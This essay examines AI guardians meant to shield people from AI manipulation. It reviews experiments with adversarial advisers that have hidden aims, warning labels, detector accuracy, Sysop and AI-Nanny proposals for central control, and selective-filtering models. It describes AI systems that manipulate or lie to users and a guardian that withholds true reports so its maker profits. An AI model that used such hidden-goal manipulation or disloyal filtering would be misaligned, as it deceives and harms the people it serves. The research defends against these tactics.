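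Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on its manipulative replies and could click to see the phrase in question, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

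| Test | What it measured | Without the warning | With the warning | Cost when the AI was honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Decisions the adversarial AI wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points fewer good decisions |
| Smith and colleagues | Shift towards the AI's aim, on a 100-point scale | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | Not tested |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Manipulative suggestions that people followed | 71.7% | 53.7% | Not tested |
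| Orchinik and Rand | Shift towards the AI's position, on a 100-point scale | 8.4 points | About half as large | Not tested |

The last column matters because a warning that made people reject everything an AI told them would score perfectly in the other three experiments. Orchinik and Rand found that their notice did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, which is somewhat reassuring. But people can trust AI in general and still dismiss a good argument from the AI they are talking to, and Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

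In their study, a few sentences of general warning cut persuasion by about 46%, and telling people which way the AI would argue did no better. The warden cut its adversary's success by 54%. The outcomes are too different for a direct comparison, but much of the warden's benefit might come from reminding people to be suspicious. Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know whether people respond to the warden's presence, its alerts or its advice. In their simulations, an instruction to be sceptical did about as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better. Manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points more often when a fixed risk notice replaced the warden's explanations, so the explanations mattered to language models, but researchers have yet to test this with people. If a general notice provides most of the benefit, it has the advantage of costing almost nothing and not requiring access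 to anyone's messages.

The notice worked where labels that only identify a message as coming from an AI have not, presumably because it tells people about a motive. Its effect may fade with repetition. Each participant took part only once, and Smith et al. and Poonsiriwong et al. both cite research showing that people come to ignore warnings they see repeatedly. A guardian that seldom gives warnings might hold people's attention for longer, but none of these studies tested one over months of use.

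More demanding warnings did not work better. In another group in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people had to type a reply to the dog before the conversation could continue. They followed 63.0% of the manipulative suggestions, which was not reliably different from the rate with no warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result gives some support to Forethought's preference for gentle prompts that a user can ignore.

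The dismissable warnings changed what people chose without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. Half of the people with no warning picked a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the dog's warnings. But 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warned group reported no more manipulation afterwards than the others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that such a monitor is itself "a second layer of persuasion" and needs independent auditing.

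People who do notice a warning may not know what to do about it. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, 40.5% of the messages from people shown labels showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so they couldn't leave before then, though leaving might have been the safest course. Smith and colleagues worry that labels could make people think it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. The retired man would probably be better off ending the conversation than reading a guardian AI's comments on it.

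### Recognising manipulation from the text

Smith and colleagues got their large effect partly by avoiding the hardest problem, which is detecting manipulation from the conversation alone. Their manipulative AI had to plan its tactic before writing each reply, and the labels came from that plan, which a real guardian would not have. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics and hidden aims from just the text, it scored between 0.01 and 0.11 for agreement with two human readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two readers did not agree very well with each other either, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49.

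The model behind the cartoon dog did much better, matching the planned schedule of tricks on about 80% of messages. But its task was easier, because it had to recognise five kinds of trick, several of them blatant, and two human readers agreed well on which messages contained one (0.78 on the same scale). By contrast, Smith and colleagues had made their AI subtler after people in a small preliminary study saw through an earlier version. Detectors may therefore work best on manipulation that a careful person would notice without help.

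Even with 80% agreement, most alarms can be false when manipulation is rare. In the group with dismissable warnings, the model caught nearly nine of the ten planned tricks but also raised about four alarms over the other 18 messages, so about two-thirds of its alarms were right. If only one message in a hundred were manipulative, the same error rates would produce about 23 alarms per hundred messages, and only one alarm in 27 would be right. Someone with that guardian would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

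Researchers need examples of manipulation to build better detectors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) labelled 4,000 film dialogues for *MentalManip*. Film dialogue follows dramatic conventions, so *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduces a collection from reality shows, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) adds 5,000 dialogues from web videos.

All of these show people manipulating people. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) instead contains generated conversations in which a chatbot manipulates a simulated user, tries to persuade them or simply helps. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) adds 630 generated conversations to study covert sales tactics. Generated conversations are easy to produce, and the chatbot's intention in each is known, but a detector trained on them may mostly learn how language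 models act when someone asks them to be manipulative. A commercial chatbot that has come to flatter users because they reward it could behave differently.

Scams are probably easier to detect than most manipulation, because the scammer eventually asks for something recognisable, such as bank details. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants respond to a simulated phone scam in five stages. One group gets no alerts, another gets a single alert when the caller asks for financial information, and a third gets continuous predictions of what the caller will say next. The third approach is promising in principle, because it's hard to trust a caller who keeps saying what the guardian has just predicted. But every participant hears a scam, so the study can't measure the harm of warning people about an honest caller.

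In two other projects, people judge conversations themselves. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) compares people who have an AI's help in spotting scammers with people who don't. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) includes harmless conversations as well as scams, and examines how people respond when the detector is wrong. Its trial of the detector is exploratory and has no control group.

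### What people do with a wrong verdict

An older, larger experiment tested the same question with fact-checks instead of warnings. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdict on each headline. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

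ChatGPT's verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people took its uncertainty to mean the story might be true. Fact-checks written by humans improved people's judgement by 18 points, mainly by increasing their belief in true headlines.

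The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, since ChatGPT 3.5 was far weaker than current models and had no information about many of the events. People's tendency to follow its mistakes is more likely to carry over to current models. As AI fact-checkers become more accurate, people may have less reason to doubt the mistakes that remain. *Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, 2026), a more recent study, reports that a wearable fact-checker helped people tell true claims from false ones as they listened. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, describing the same work, say it also showed that a fact-checker that makes mistakes can turn people away from accurate information.

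The human fact-checks helped mostly by confirming what was true, whereas the warden comments only when it detects something suspicious. An advisory guardian could also confirm true claims. If it sometimes told the retired man that an adviser's figures were correct, it might offset some of the excess caution its warnings cause, although it would then also be vouching for people.

### Dishonest advisers

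None of these experiments gave people a dishonest protector. The closest evidence concerns dishonest advisers, such as the adversarial consultant and broker in the warden experiment. Sabour (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, describes a similar trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with one of three AIs. One was neutral and two had hidden objectives. The third also had established psychological tactics to use. The AIs with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful choices with or without these tactics.

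In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the AI adviser's only goal is to get participants to choose the answers it argues for, correct or not. Its instructions allow it to lie, encourage it to build rapport, and state that participants have signed a waiver accepting that it may deceive them. Few people would sign such a waiver before installing a guardian, and most would assume it was on their side.

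A dishonest warden could steer people's decisions without recommending anything, by raising suspicions about honest advisers whose advice conflicted with its goal. The false alarms suggest that this might work, since they lowered honest AIs' success by 8.6 points even though they were unintended. Researchers could test this with a small change to Wachowiak and colleagues' design, by giving the hidden goal to the warden and making every other AI honest.

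## One trusted system that protects everyone

A personal guardian does nothing for people who can't afford or don't want one. A central guardian would protect them too, because it would act against manipulators directly. However, the best-known designs aim to stop violence and dangerous technology, and it is much less clear how they would stop manipulation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) gave the fullest early description in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length paper for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He called the idea the Sysop Scenario, after the system operators who run computer networks.

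### The Sysop Scenario

The Sysop is a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. On a computer, a program has to ask the operating system before it changes a file, and the request fails if the program has no right to that file. In the Sysop Scenario, physical actions work the same way. People can do what they like with the matter they own, but anyone who tries to turn theirs into a laser aimed at your house gets an error message and no laser. Nor can they take more than their share of the solar system, or upgrade another person's mind against that person's will. Someone who hates interference might otherwise never notice the Sysop. (Yudkowsky admitted that the laser example sounded like a child's fantasy. He meant it only to show that an all-powerful system need not be a meddlesome one.)

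Yudkowsky developed the idea partly in response to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. He wondered why these communities had all become peaceful, and gave two reasons to doubt that real ones would.

The first is that an aggressor would eventually turn up. Suppose each new superintelligent AI founds a community with its own idea of what is good. Most of these AIs would be harmless, but each has some chance of being an aggressor, so if new ones keep appearing, one eventually will be. It would overrun everyone not already protected by another superintelligence.

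If each AI independently has a probability *q* of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among *n* AIs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, that is 63% for 100 AIs and over 99% for 500. This near-certainty depends on *q* staying at about the same level as AIs are added. If the first AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the chance of at least one aggressor stays below 2%, however many AIs there are. The probability could fall in this way if established communities got better at inspecting newcomers.

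Yudkowsky's second argument assumes that defences are perfect, so they keep rescuers out of a community as well as aggressors. A community's rulers could then create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could intervene. The only remedy would be a power already present in every community before its defences went up.

He thought that either attack or defence might win once technology reached its limits, and his two arguments cover one case each. Neither covers an intermediate case, where defences can hold off a single aggressor but not an alliance of neighbours. Independent communities might then be able to police each other without a Sysop.

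Yudkowsky said he would no longer have a reason to favour a Sysop if someone showed that neither problem existed, or that a Sysop wouldn't solve them. He treated common objections, such as the claim that no single entity can be trusted with power, as factual claims that would count against the scheme if true. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, a mailing-list post from December 2001, he called the Sysop a prediction rather than a decision, because the first benevolent superintelligence would work out for itself whether the world needed one.

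His later writing is more cautious about what the builders of such a system should decide. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the system start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. He hoped it would settle on a few background rules that anyone could learn. But he refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

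In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it. He has since declared *Creating Friendly AI* obsolete. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page he helped write, recommends the 2004 proposal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated goals. By 2025 he was calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, according to the blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025).

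### Other versions of a central protector

The Sysop is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world democracy or a dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom thinks that some singleton will probably form eventually, but his category includes terrible examples as well as the outcome Yudkowsky hoped for.

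The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something more modest and temporary in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He describes an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would delay the arrival of vastly superhuman AI while people worked out how to manage it, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that people will be unable to keep watch unaided. He adds that an AI Nanny should be much easier to build than an AI that stays benevolent while becoming vastly more intelligent, and that a permanent freeze on technology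 would be undesirable.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes several futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). His "protector god" looks after people while preserving their feeling of being in control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. His "benevolent dictator" runs society openly, under strict rules that most people accept. His "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence, so it would not protect people from manipulation by lesser AIs. The protector god might, but it would itself have to deceive people about who was running their lives.

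### From lasers to sermons

The Sysop needs very little judgement to stop a laser from burning down a house. It can measure the beam's direction and power and check whether the house is in its path. It doesn't have to know why someone built the laser or what mood the house's owner is in, because neither affects whether the house will burn.

Suppose a preacher asks an AI for a sermon that will win converts. The AI writes thousands of drafts, tests them on simulated listeners and keeps the most effective one. The preacher believes every word and delivers it to 200 visitors, and 100 of them convert. A central guardian would have to decide whether this was manipulation.

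The guardian can't tell whether the sermon was manipulative from the number of converts, since sound arguments also persuade people and manipulation can fail. It has to look at what the sermon said. Suppose the sermon warned that unbelievers go to hell. That warning gives people a reason to act if hell exists, but misleads them if it doesn't, so the guardian can't classify it without taking a position on whether hell exists.

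Intent is no easier to judge. The preacher is sincere, and the AI may have no views about hell. If the winning draft exploits grief, perhaps nobody intended it to, and it won only because it scored well.

The guardian also has to consider how the sermon affects each listener. One convert is a student who has read theology for a year and heard an answer to the objection that was holding her back. Another is a widow who buried her husband last week and converted when the preacher promised that she would see him again. The same sermon gave the student a reason and exploited the widow's grief. Blocking it would deny the student an argument she was entitled to hear, but allowing it would leave the widow unprotected. To block it only for the widow, the guardian would need to know every listener as well as a personal guardian does, including people who never asked for a guardian.

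Consent isn't a simple test either. The Sysop's rule against upgrading people's minds without their permission would presumably also cover a machine that rewired the widow's brain. But she came to the sermon willingly, and people seldom agree beforehand to having their minds changed, even by good reasons. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once wanted to rule out any effect on a person without their consent, however small. He was no longer sure, because removing all such effects would remove much of human nature.

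A superintelligent guardian might be able to predict whether the widow would have converted on a calmer day, which no human could do reliably. But people disagree about what counts as manipulation even when they have the same facts, as the two human readers in Smith and colleagues' experiment often did. More intelligence wouldn't show which reader's idea of manipulation was right.

### Inspecting the author instead of the sermon

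A central guardian would have one advantage over a personal one: it could examine the AI that wrote the sermon. The widow's personal guardian would see only the finished text. A system with authority over everyone could demand to see the manipulator's plans, which Smith and colleagues relied on for their labels.

Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of very tentative ideas, describes a way to do this without destroying privacy. An AI inspector would have full access to a private computer, report whether a crime is taking place there, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that everyone can check how it works. The paper doesn't apply the idea to persuasion, but such an inspector could report that the preacher's AI had picked drafts for their effect on the recently bereaved, and forget the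 rest of the preacher's files.

They also think that important social values may be fragile when AI shapes culture and propaganda, and that societies may have to act deliberately to preserve the conditions for reflection. One implication is that freedom of speech needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in that area. They compare this with campaign finance laws, which may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations.

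The comparison helps because a limit on campaign spending doesn't require anyone to judge whether an advertisement is fair. A similar limit on persuasion might restrict how many drafts an AI may test on simulated listeners, or how long and fast its replies may be, since AI's advantage over coached debaters depended on length and speed. Limiting length and speed wouldn't help much with the sermon, which a human delivers at human speed, but limiting testing might. The guardian could enforce either limit without judging what the sermon says about hell.

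### A single point of failure

If one country's government goes bad, other countries limit the damage. Bostrom notes that rivals may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies give reformers a model to copy. None of this would work against a bad singleton, because nobody would be outside it.

One reply is Yudkowsky's card argument, that having many independent powers is not much safer if any one of them can destroy the rest. This is convincing for weapons but less so for manipulation. If one town falls for a manipulative preacher, the next town still has its own beliefs and can see what happened. The argument would be more convincing for manipulation if someone found a message that worked on almost anyone, since it could spread from town to town. Current AI is a long way from producing such a message, at least judging by experiments, where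 its effects are limited and fade.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel also argue that power corrupts people because of how humans evolved, and that an AI need not have the same weakness. Even if they are right, a sincere guardian could still fail because it had a bad definition of manipulation. Goertzel wants his Nanny to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, but he concedes that it could misunderstand this instruction too. *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry, reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI. That undermines Goertzel's case for building the Nanny first. Limiting its intelligence might make it easier to control, but deciding what it should do about the sermon would be just as hard.

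Ordinary errors matter as well as disasters. If a central guardian wrongly blocks the sermon, nobody hears it, so nobody can notice that it was harmless. With many separate guardians, some would probably let it through, and people could discover the error by comparing what their guardians blocked.

### One definition for every culture

Societies agree much less about how people may influence each other than about acts like arson, which almost all of them condemn. Fasting, public confession, hours of chanting and the shaming of sinners all affect judgement, and each is respected in some places but seen as a warning sign of a cult in others.

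Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 to take the decision away from the programmers and base it on humanity as a whole. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. That makes sense for catastrophes, but it could be dangerous for speech, because blocking a sermon counts as preventing something. He accepted that if 80% of people still had selfish wishes after reflection, they might outvote the other 20%, and he saw no way to rule this out without imposing his own views on everyone.

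Goertzel's majority test has a similar weakness. In a country where nine people in ten share a religion, most of them might be happy to see a small sect's sermon blocked without ever thinking of their own religion's sermons as manipulation. A majority test gives minorities the least protection, even though they are the people most at risk from a common definition.

Some people would also reject the arrangement no matter how fair its method was. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that working out what everyone would want on reflection is an attempt to be fair, like splitting a pie equally instead of seizing it. But someone who gets an equal share can still object that nobody asked whether they wanted the pie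 split.

### An error that nobody could vote out

In March 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the same mailing list, objected that a permanent Sysop might eventually change in some unforeseen way and need correcting. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that the AI would have taken the role because that seemed the best way to be benevolent, not because anyone had programmed it to be a Sysop. It would therefore give up the role if the arrangement broke down, he wrote, and people could then leave.

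This works only if the AI can still recognise that the arrangement has broken down. Bostrom warns that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might remain stable forever. A guardian of minds might become permanent without intending to. If it blocked a certain kind of religious argument for 50 years, most people would grow up without hearing that argument, and a referendum on the policy would probably pass easily. By contrast, someone whom a Sysop wrongly stops from building a harmless machine knows what they wanted and can complain.

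An advantage of Goertzel's time limit is that it takes effect even if nobody notices a mistake. But 200 years is about eight generations, and at the end the Nanny hands power to another AI rather than back to voters. The Nanny is also instructed to prevent any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals, which might include the tools people would need to replace it. The limit is also optional, since the abstract of Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a Nanny that holds off superhuman AI forever.

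However, a decision to have no guardian could be just as hard to reverse. If a manipulator won over most voters first, those voters would reject any protection from it. The risk of permanence is therefore a reason to keep the rules narrow and give them an expiry date, not to have no rules at all.

### A small common rule with personal guardians on top

Yudkowsky briefly considered a mixed scheme in 2001. Communities would run their own local systems, or "Sysop skins", on top of the Sysop, which would step in only if someone tried something like creating and abusing a conscious being. He doubted it would happen, mainly because it didn't seem strange enough to be the real future. Tegmark's benevolent dictator similarly divides the world into sectors with different local rules, applies a few rules everywhere, and lets people move between sectors.

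The local systems that protect people from manipulation could be personal guardians. The common rule would then cover only practices that an inspector can identify without judging a message's content. It might forbid tampering with another person's guardian, limit how much an AI may test its messages, and require a notice of who commissioned a message and what the AI was trying to achieve. Like Orchinik and Rand's notice, this notice would have to warn people about motives, not merely mention AI.

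Under this scheme, the preacher would have to tell his visitors that an AI had chosen the sermon for its power to convert them. Neither the widow's guardian nor the student's would have to decide whether the sermon should exist. The widow's might suggest that she wait a month before joining, while the student's would have no reason to say anything.

| | Central guardian | Personal guardians | Common rule with personal guardians |
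|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines manipulation | One system, for everyone | Each person and their guardian | A common rule for a few practices, and each person for the rest |
| Evidence available | The message and the AI that wrote it | The message and the person receiving it | All of these |
| People without a guardian | Protected | Unprotected | Partly protected |
| Reach of one mistake | Everyone | Usually one person | Everyone if the rule is wrong, otherwise usually one person |
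| How people correct it | They may be unable to | They change guardians | They change guardians, or campaign to change the rule |

The mixed scheme looks like the best of the three for the near future, partly because it may not need a superintelligence. Governments could enforce the common rule against most companies as they enforce other laws. But if a manipulator became too powerful for any government to control, the enforcer would have to be more powerful still, and would be something like a singleton. A narrow rule would then limit the harm from the enforcer's honest mistakes, but wouldn't restrain the enforcer if it decided to ignore the rule.

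The common rule might also be hard to keep minimal. Suppose the preacher persuades his new congregation to install guardians he has set up to treat every argument from outside as manipulation. This is a mild version of the sealed community that Yudkowsky worried about, and nobody inside has a guardian that would point it out. To prevent it, the rule would have to guarantee every member some contact with outsiders that no guardian can filter. It would also have to give children some protection from guardians their parents chose. Many parents would see that as an attack on their right to raise their children in their faith, so even a minimal rule would soon have to take sides.

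## Whether filtering is itself a way of shaping belief

The preacher who set up his congregation's guardians could have them keep outside arguments away without saying anything false. Filtering means ranking, summarising, delaying or withholding information before a person sees it. A guardian AI that only selects among true reports may still be able to determine what someone believes, even though filtering looks mild compared with lying. How far it can do this depends on whether the person knows about the selection and adjusts for it.

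### Ten true reports

Suppose a woman wants to know whether a new bypass would reduce traffic in her town. She has no view to begin with, so she gives the claim even odds (1 to 1, or 50%). Ten true reports bear on it, five for and five against. They are independent and equally strong, so each report in favour doubles her odds and each report against halves them. If she reads all ten, her odds are

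2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1

and she is still at 50%.

Now suppose her guardian withholds three of the opposing reports without her knowing. She reads five reports for the claim and two against, and her odds become

2⁵ × (1/2)² = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. Every report she read was true, and she gave each one the right weight. Her only mistake was to treat seven reports as if they were all the evidence.

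The guardian could have produced other results from the same ten reports. Withholding one opposing report would have taken her to 67%, two to 80% and all five to 97%. By withholding supporting reports instead, it could have taken her as low as 3%.

If she knew there were ten reports and that her guardian only withholds opposing ones, she could correct for this. Three missing reports would mean three more halvings, which would bring her back to 50%. But many people don't make this correction even when they have all the information they need. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, had a computer draw six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for estimating their average accurately. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that fitted their guess, and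 added others only if fewer than three fitted. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses high, and then sees 110, 130 and 150. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, with an expected value of 70 each, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. A substantial share of participants answered as if the missing numbers didn't exist. Among those with a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or didn't correct at all. An on-screen reminder about the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people hadn't thought of them.

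*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of this neglect, in an investment game where people learned from others' results. Enke's participants had just passed a test on the rule, so someone who installed a guardian two years ago and rarely thinks about it would presumably do worse.

Selection is limited by the true reports available. If one of the ten reports supported the bypass and nine opposed it, withholding all nine would bring the woman only to 67%. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes an experiment consistent with this. Language models allowed to lie could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. People also trusted AI more after a model had promoted a conspiracy than after it had debunked one. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less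 effective at promoting conspiracies.

A rule against lying is therefore worth having, but it helps most where the evidence is lopsided, as it presumably is for most conspiracy theories. On questions with plenty of true material on both sides, such as many political and personal ones, a guardian could obey the rule and still lead someone to either answer. A guardian also might not notice someone else doing this. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that selected and arranged true fragments led most of the models they tested to accept claims the fragments didn't establish.

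### When the person knows the rule

Telling people how the filter works helps, but Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that it isn't always enough, even for someone who reasons perfectly. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct and has to report the full result to a judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but she still convicts 60% of defendants.

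The same numbers apply to a guardian. Suppose a charity trustee has to decide on 100 grant proposals. She knows that 30 are good, but not which ones. Each of the 70 bad proposals has a flaw that one true report exposes, and no such reports exist about the good ones. She accepts a proposal if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. The reports reach her only through her guardian, whose maker profits whenever she accepts a proposal.

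The guardian withholds 30 of the 70 damaging reports, chosen at random, and she knows this rule. When she does get a report, she knows the proposal is bad and rejects it. When she gets none, either the proposal is good or the guardian has withheld the report on it:

P(no report) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(good, given no report) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

So she sees no report on 60 of the proposals, correctly judges that each of these has an even chance of being good, and accepts them all.

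| What the guardian does with the 70 damaging reports | Proposals accepted | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds all of them | 0 | 70 |
| Passes on all of them | 30 | 100 |
| Withholds 30 at random | 60 | 70 |

Her average belief hasn't changed. She gives 40 proposals no chance of being good and 60 proposals a 50% chance, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as before she read the reports. The average must stay the same for anyone who knows the rule and reasons correctly. If she expected the reports to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident before reading them.

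The guardian can change her choices because they depend only on whether her belief reaches 50%. She would reject a proposal at 30% just as she would at 0%, so the guardian loses nothing by fully exposing 40 bad proposals. Doing so raises her belief in each of the other 60 to exactly 50%, and she accepts them. It can't get her to accept more than 60, since the share she accepts times 0.5 can't exceed her average belief of 0.3. If she insisted on being 90% sure, it could get her to accept at most a third (0.3 / 0.9). If she instead gave each proposal £100 for every percentage point of her belief in it, no filter could change the total she gave.

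The trustee is also no better off for having a guardian. Although it has shown her 40 true and useful warnings, all the benefit has gone to its maker. She makes 70 right decisions out of 100, the same number as if she had rejected everything unread.

The guardian has been disloyal to her, but it is doubtful that it has manipulated her. It has not misled her, because the proposals she thinks are 50% likely to be good do have a 50% chance of being good. It has not exploited a weakness either, because the result assumes she has none. A ban on manipulation alone would therefore not stop this.

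The result depends on an assumption that Kamenica and Gentzkow consider crucial: the sender can't distort or conceal the outcome once it is known. For a guardian, this means keeping to the rule it has announced. If the trustee's guardian secretly withheld all 70 reports while she still believed it withheld 30, she would accept all 100 proposals. A published rule that outsiders can check prevents this, and it would also help the woman with the ten reports. But it also gives the trustee's guardian the credibility its scheme needs.

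Real proposals are rarely just good or bad. *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) works out when a persuader does best by revealing the truth about everything below some cutoff and lumping together everything above it, and applies this to government censorship of the media. A guardian that followed the same policy would expose the worst proposals honestly and hide the difference between the mediocre and the excellent. It would look like a good guardian to the trustee, because it would have saved her from several disasters.

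### Why no filter is neutral

Guardians can't be neutral, because there is more to read than anyone has time for. A guardian has to put some things first, and every rule for doing so favours someone. Showing the newest items first favours people who post often. A random sample favours whichever side produces the most material, which AI has made easy to do. Equal space for both sides requires a decision about what the sides are, and may give one crank as much room as a whole profession. Space in proportion to the evidence requires the guardian to judge the evidence, so its beliefs affect the user's. If the guardian passes on everything, the tired user reads whatever catches her attention, which favours the people who are best at catching it.

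Accuracy doesn't make a filter neutral either. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examines how the AI in three web browsers summarized articles from outlets across the political spectrum. The 41,331 summaries were broadly accurate, but less politically biased and less negative than the articles. Many readers would welcome that, but some news ought to be upsetting, and someone who read only the summaries would get a calmer picture of the world than the journalists had given.

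The natural reply is that people have never had neutral filters. Friends recommend some books and not others, editors reject most stories, and everyone overlooks most of what is in front of them. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, points out that selection is not bad in itself, because many supposed sources of information are terrible. If selection alone counted as manipulation, so would recommending a book, and the word would no longer single out behavior worth preventing.

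This seems right, so neutrality can't be the standard for a guardian. But a guardian's selection could still be more harmful than a friend's. If one friend doesn't mention the three reports against the bypass, another may, whereas a guardian that screens everything can keep them out of every source at once. It may also be able to predict how each item will affect a person's beliefs, which an editor who cuts a story for lack of space usually can't.

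Even an honest and reliable filter can leave serious gaps. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from a network of intelligent professors of aesthetics. They would keep him well informed about opera and ballet, but he might never learn that his country was sliding into fascism.

### Where acceptable filtering ends

If some selection is acceptable, four conditions might distinguish it from the unacceptable kind: the person chose the criteria, they can see the filter, they can recover what it withheld, and the filter targets methods of influence rather than conclusions.

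Someone can choose a filter's criteria without choosing the results. Suppose an anxious woman asks her guardian to hold back frightening health news. A year later, regulators recall her blood pressure tablets. The guardian withholds the news, as she asked, and she goes on believing that the tablets are safe. A manipulator may also influence someone before they choose the criteria, as the preacher did with his congregation.

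Making the filter visible does not solve the problem for the trustee, who knew her guardian's rule perfectly. It also fails less careful reasoners for the simpler reason Enke found, which is that people understand the rule and then forget to apply it. The on-screen reminder suggests a more useful kind of visibility. Next to the seven reports on the bypass, the guardian could display a note that it has withheld three others, all of which oppose the claim. This would probably do more good than a complete description of the filter in a settings menu.

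Letting people recover withheld items helps little if they rarely do it. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried an early version of their warning system and found that short tags under the chatbot's messages worked well, but that people rarely used a side panel listing every tactic so far. They found the amount of information overwhelming and preferred to carry on with the conversation. A folder of everything a guardian had withheld would probably be just as unpopular. People who do look may also look too late, for example after making a payment that a withheld item warned about.

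A filter that targets methods would leave every conclusion open and act only on how people argue for it. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests such a filter, a browser extension or augmented-reality display that edits text and video to remove the charisma and rhetoric but keep the ideas, or to make the actors less attractive. Of the four conditions, this one best fits a guardian's purpose, since manipulation is a matter of method. But people often disagree about which methods a message uses, as the human readers in Smith and colleagues' experiment did.

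Methods of persuasion are also connected to the conclusions they support. A charity raising money for famine relief relies on pity much more than a ministry does when it explains why it has cut foreign aid. A filter that tones down emotional appeals would therefore favour the ministry, even if it applied the same rule to both. Similarly, people who warn of a flood rely on fear more than people who deny that one is coming.

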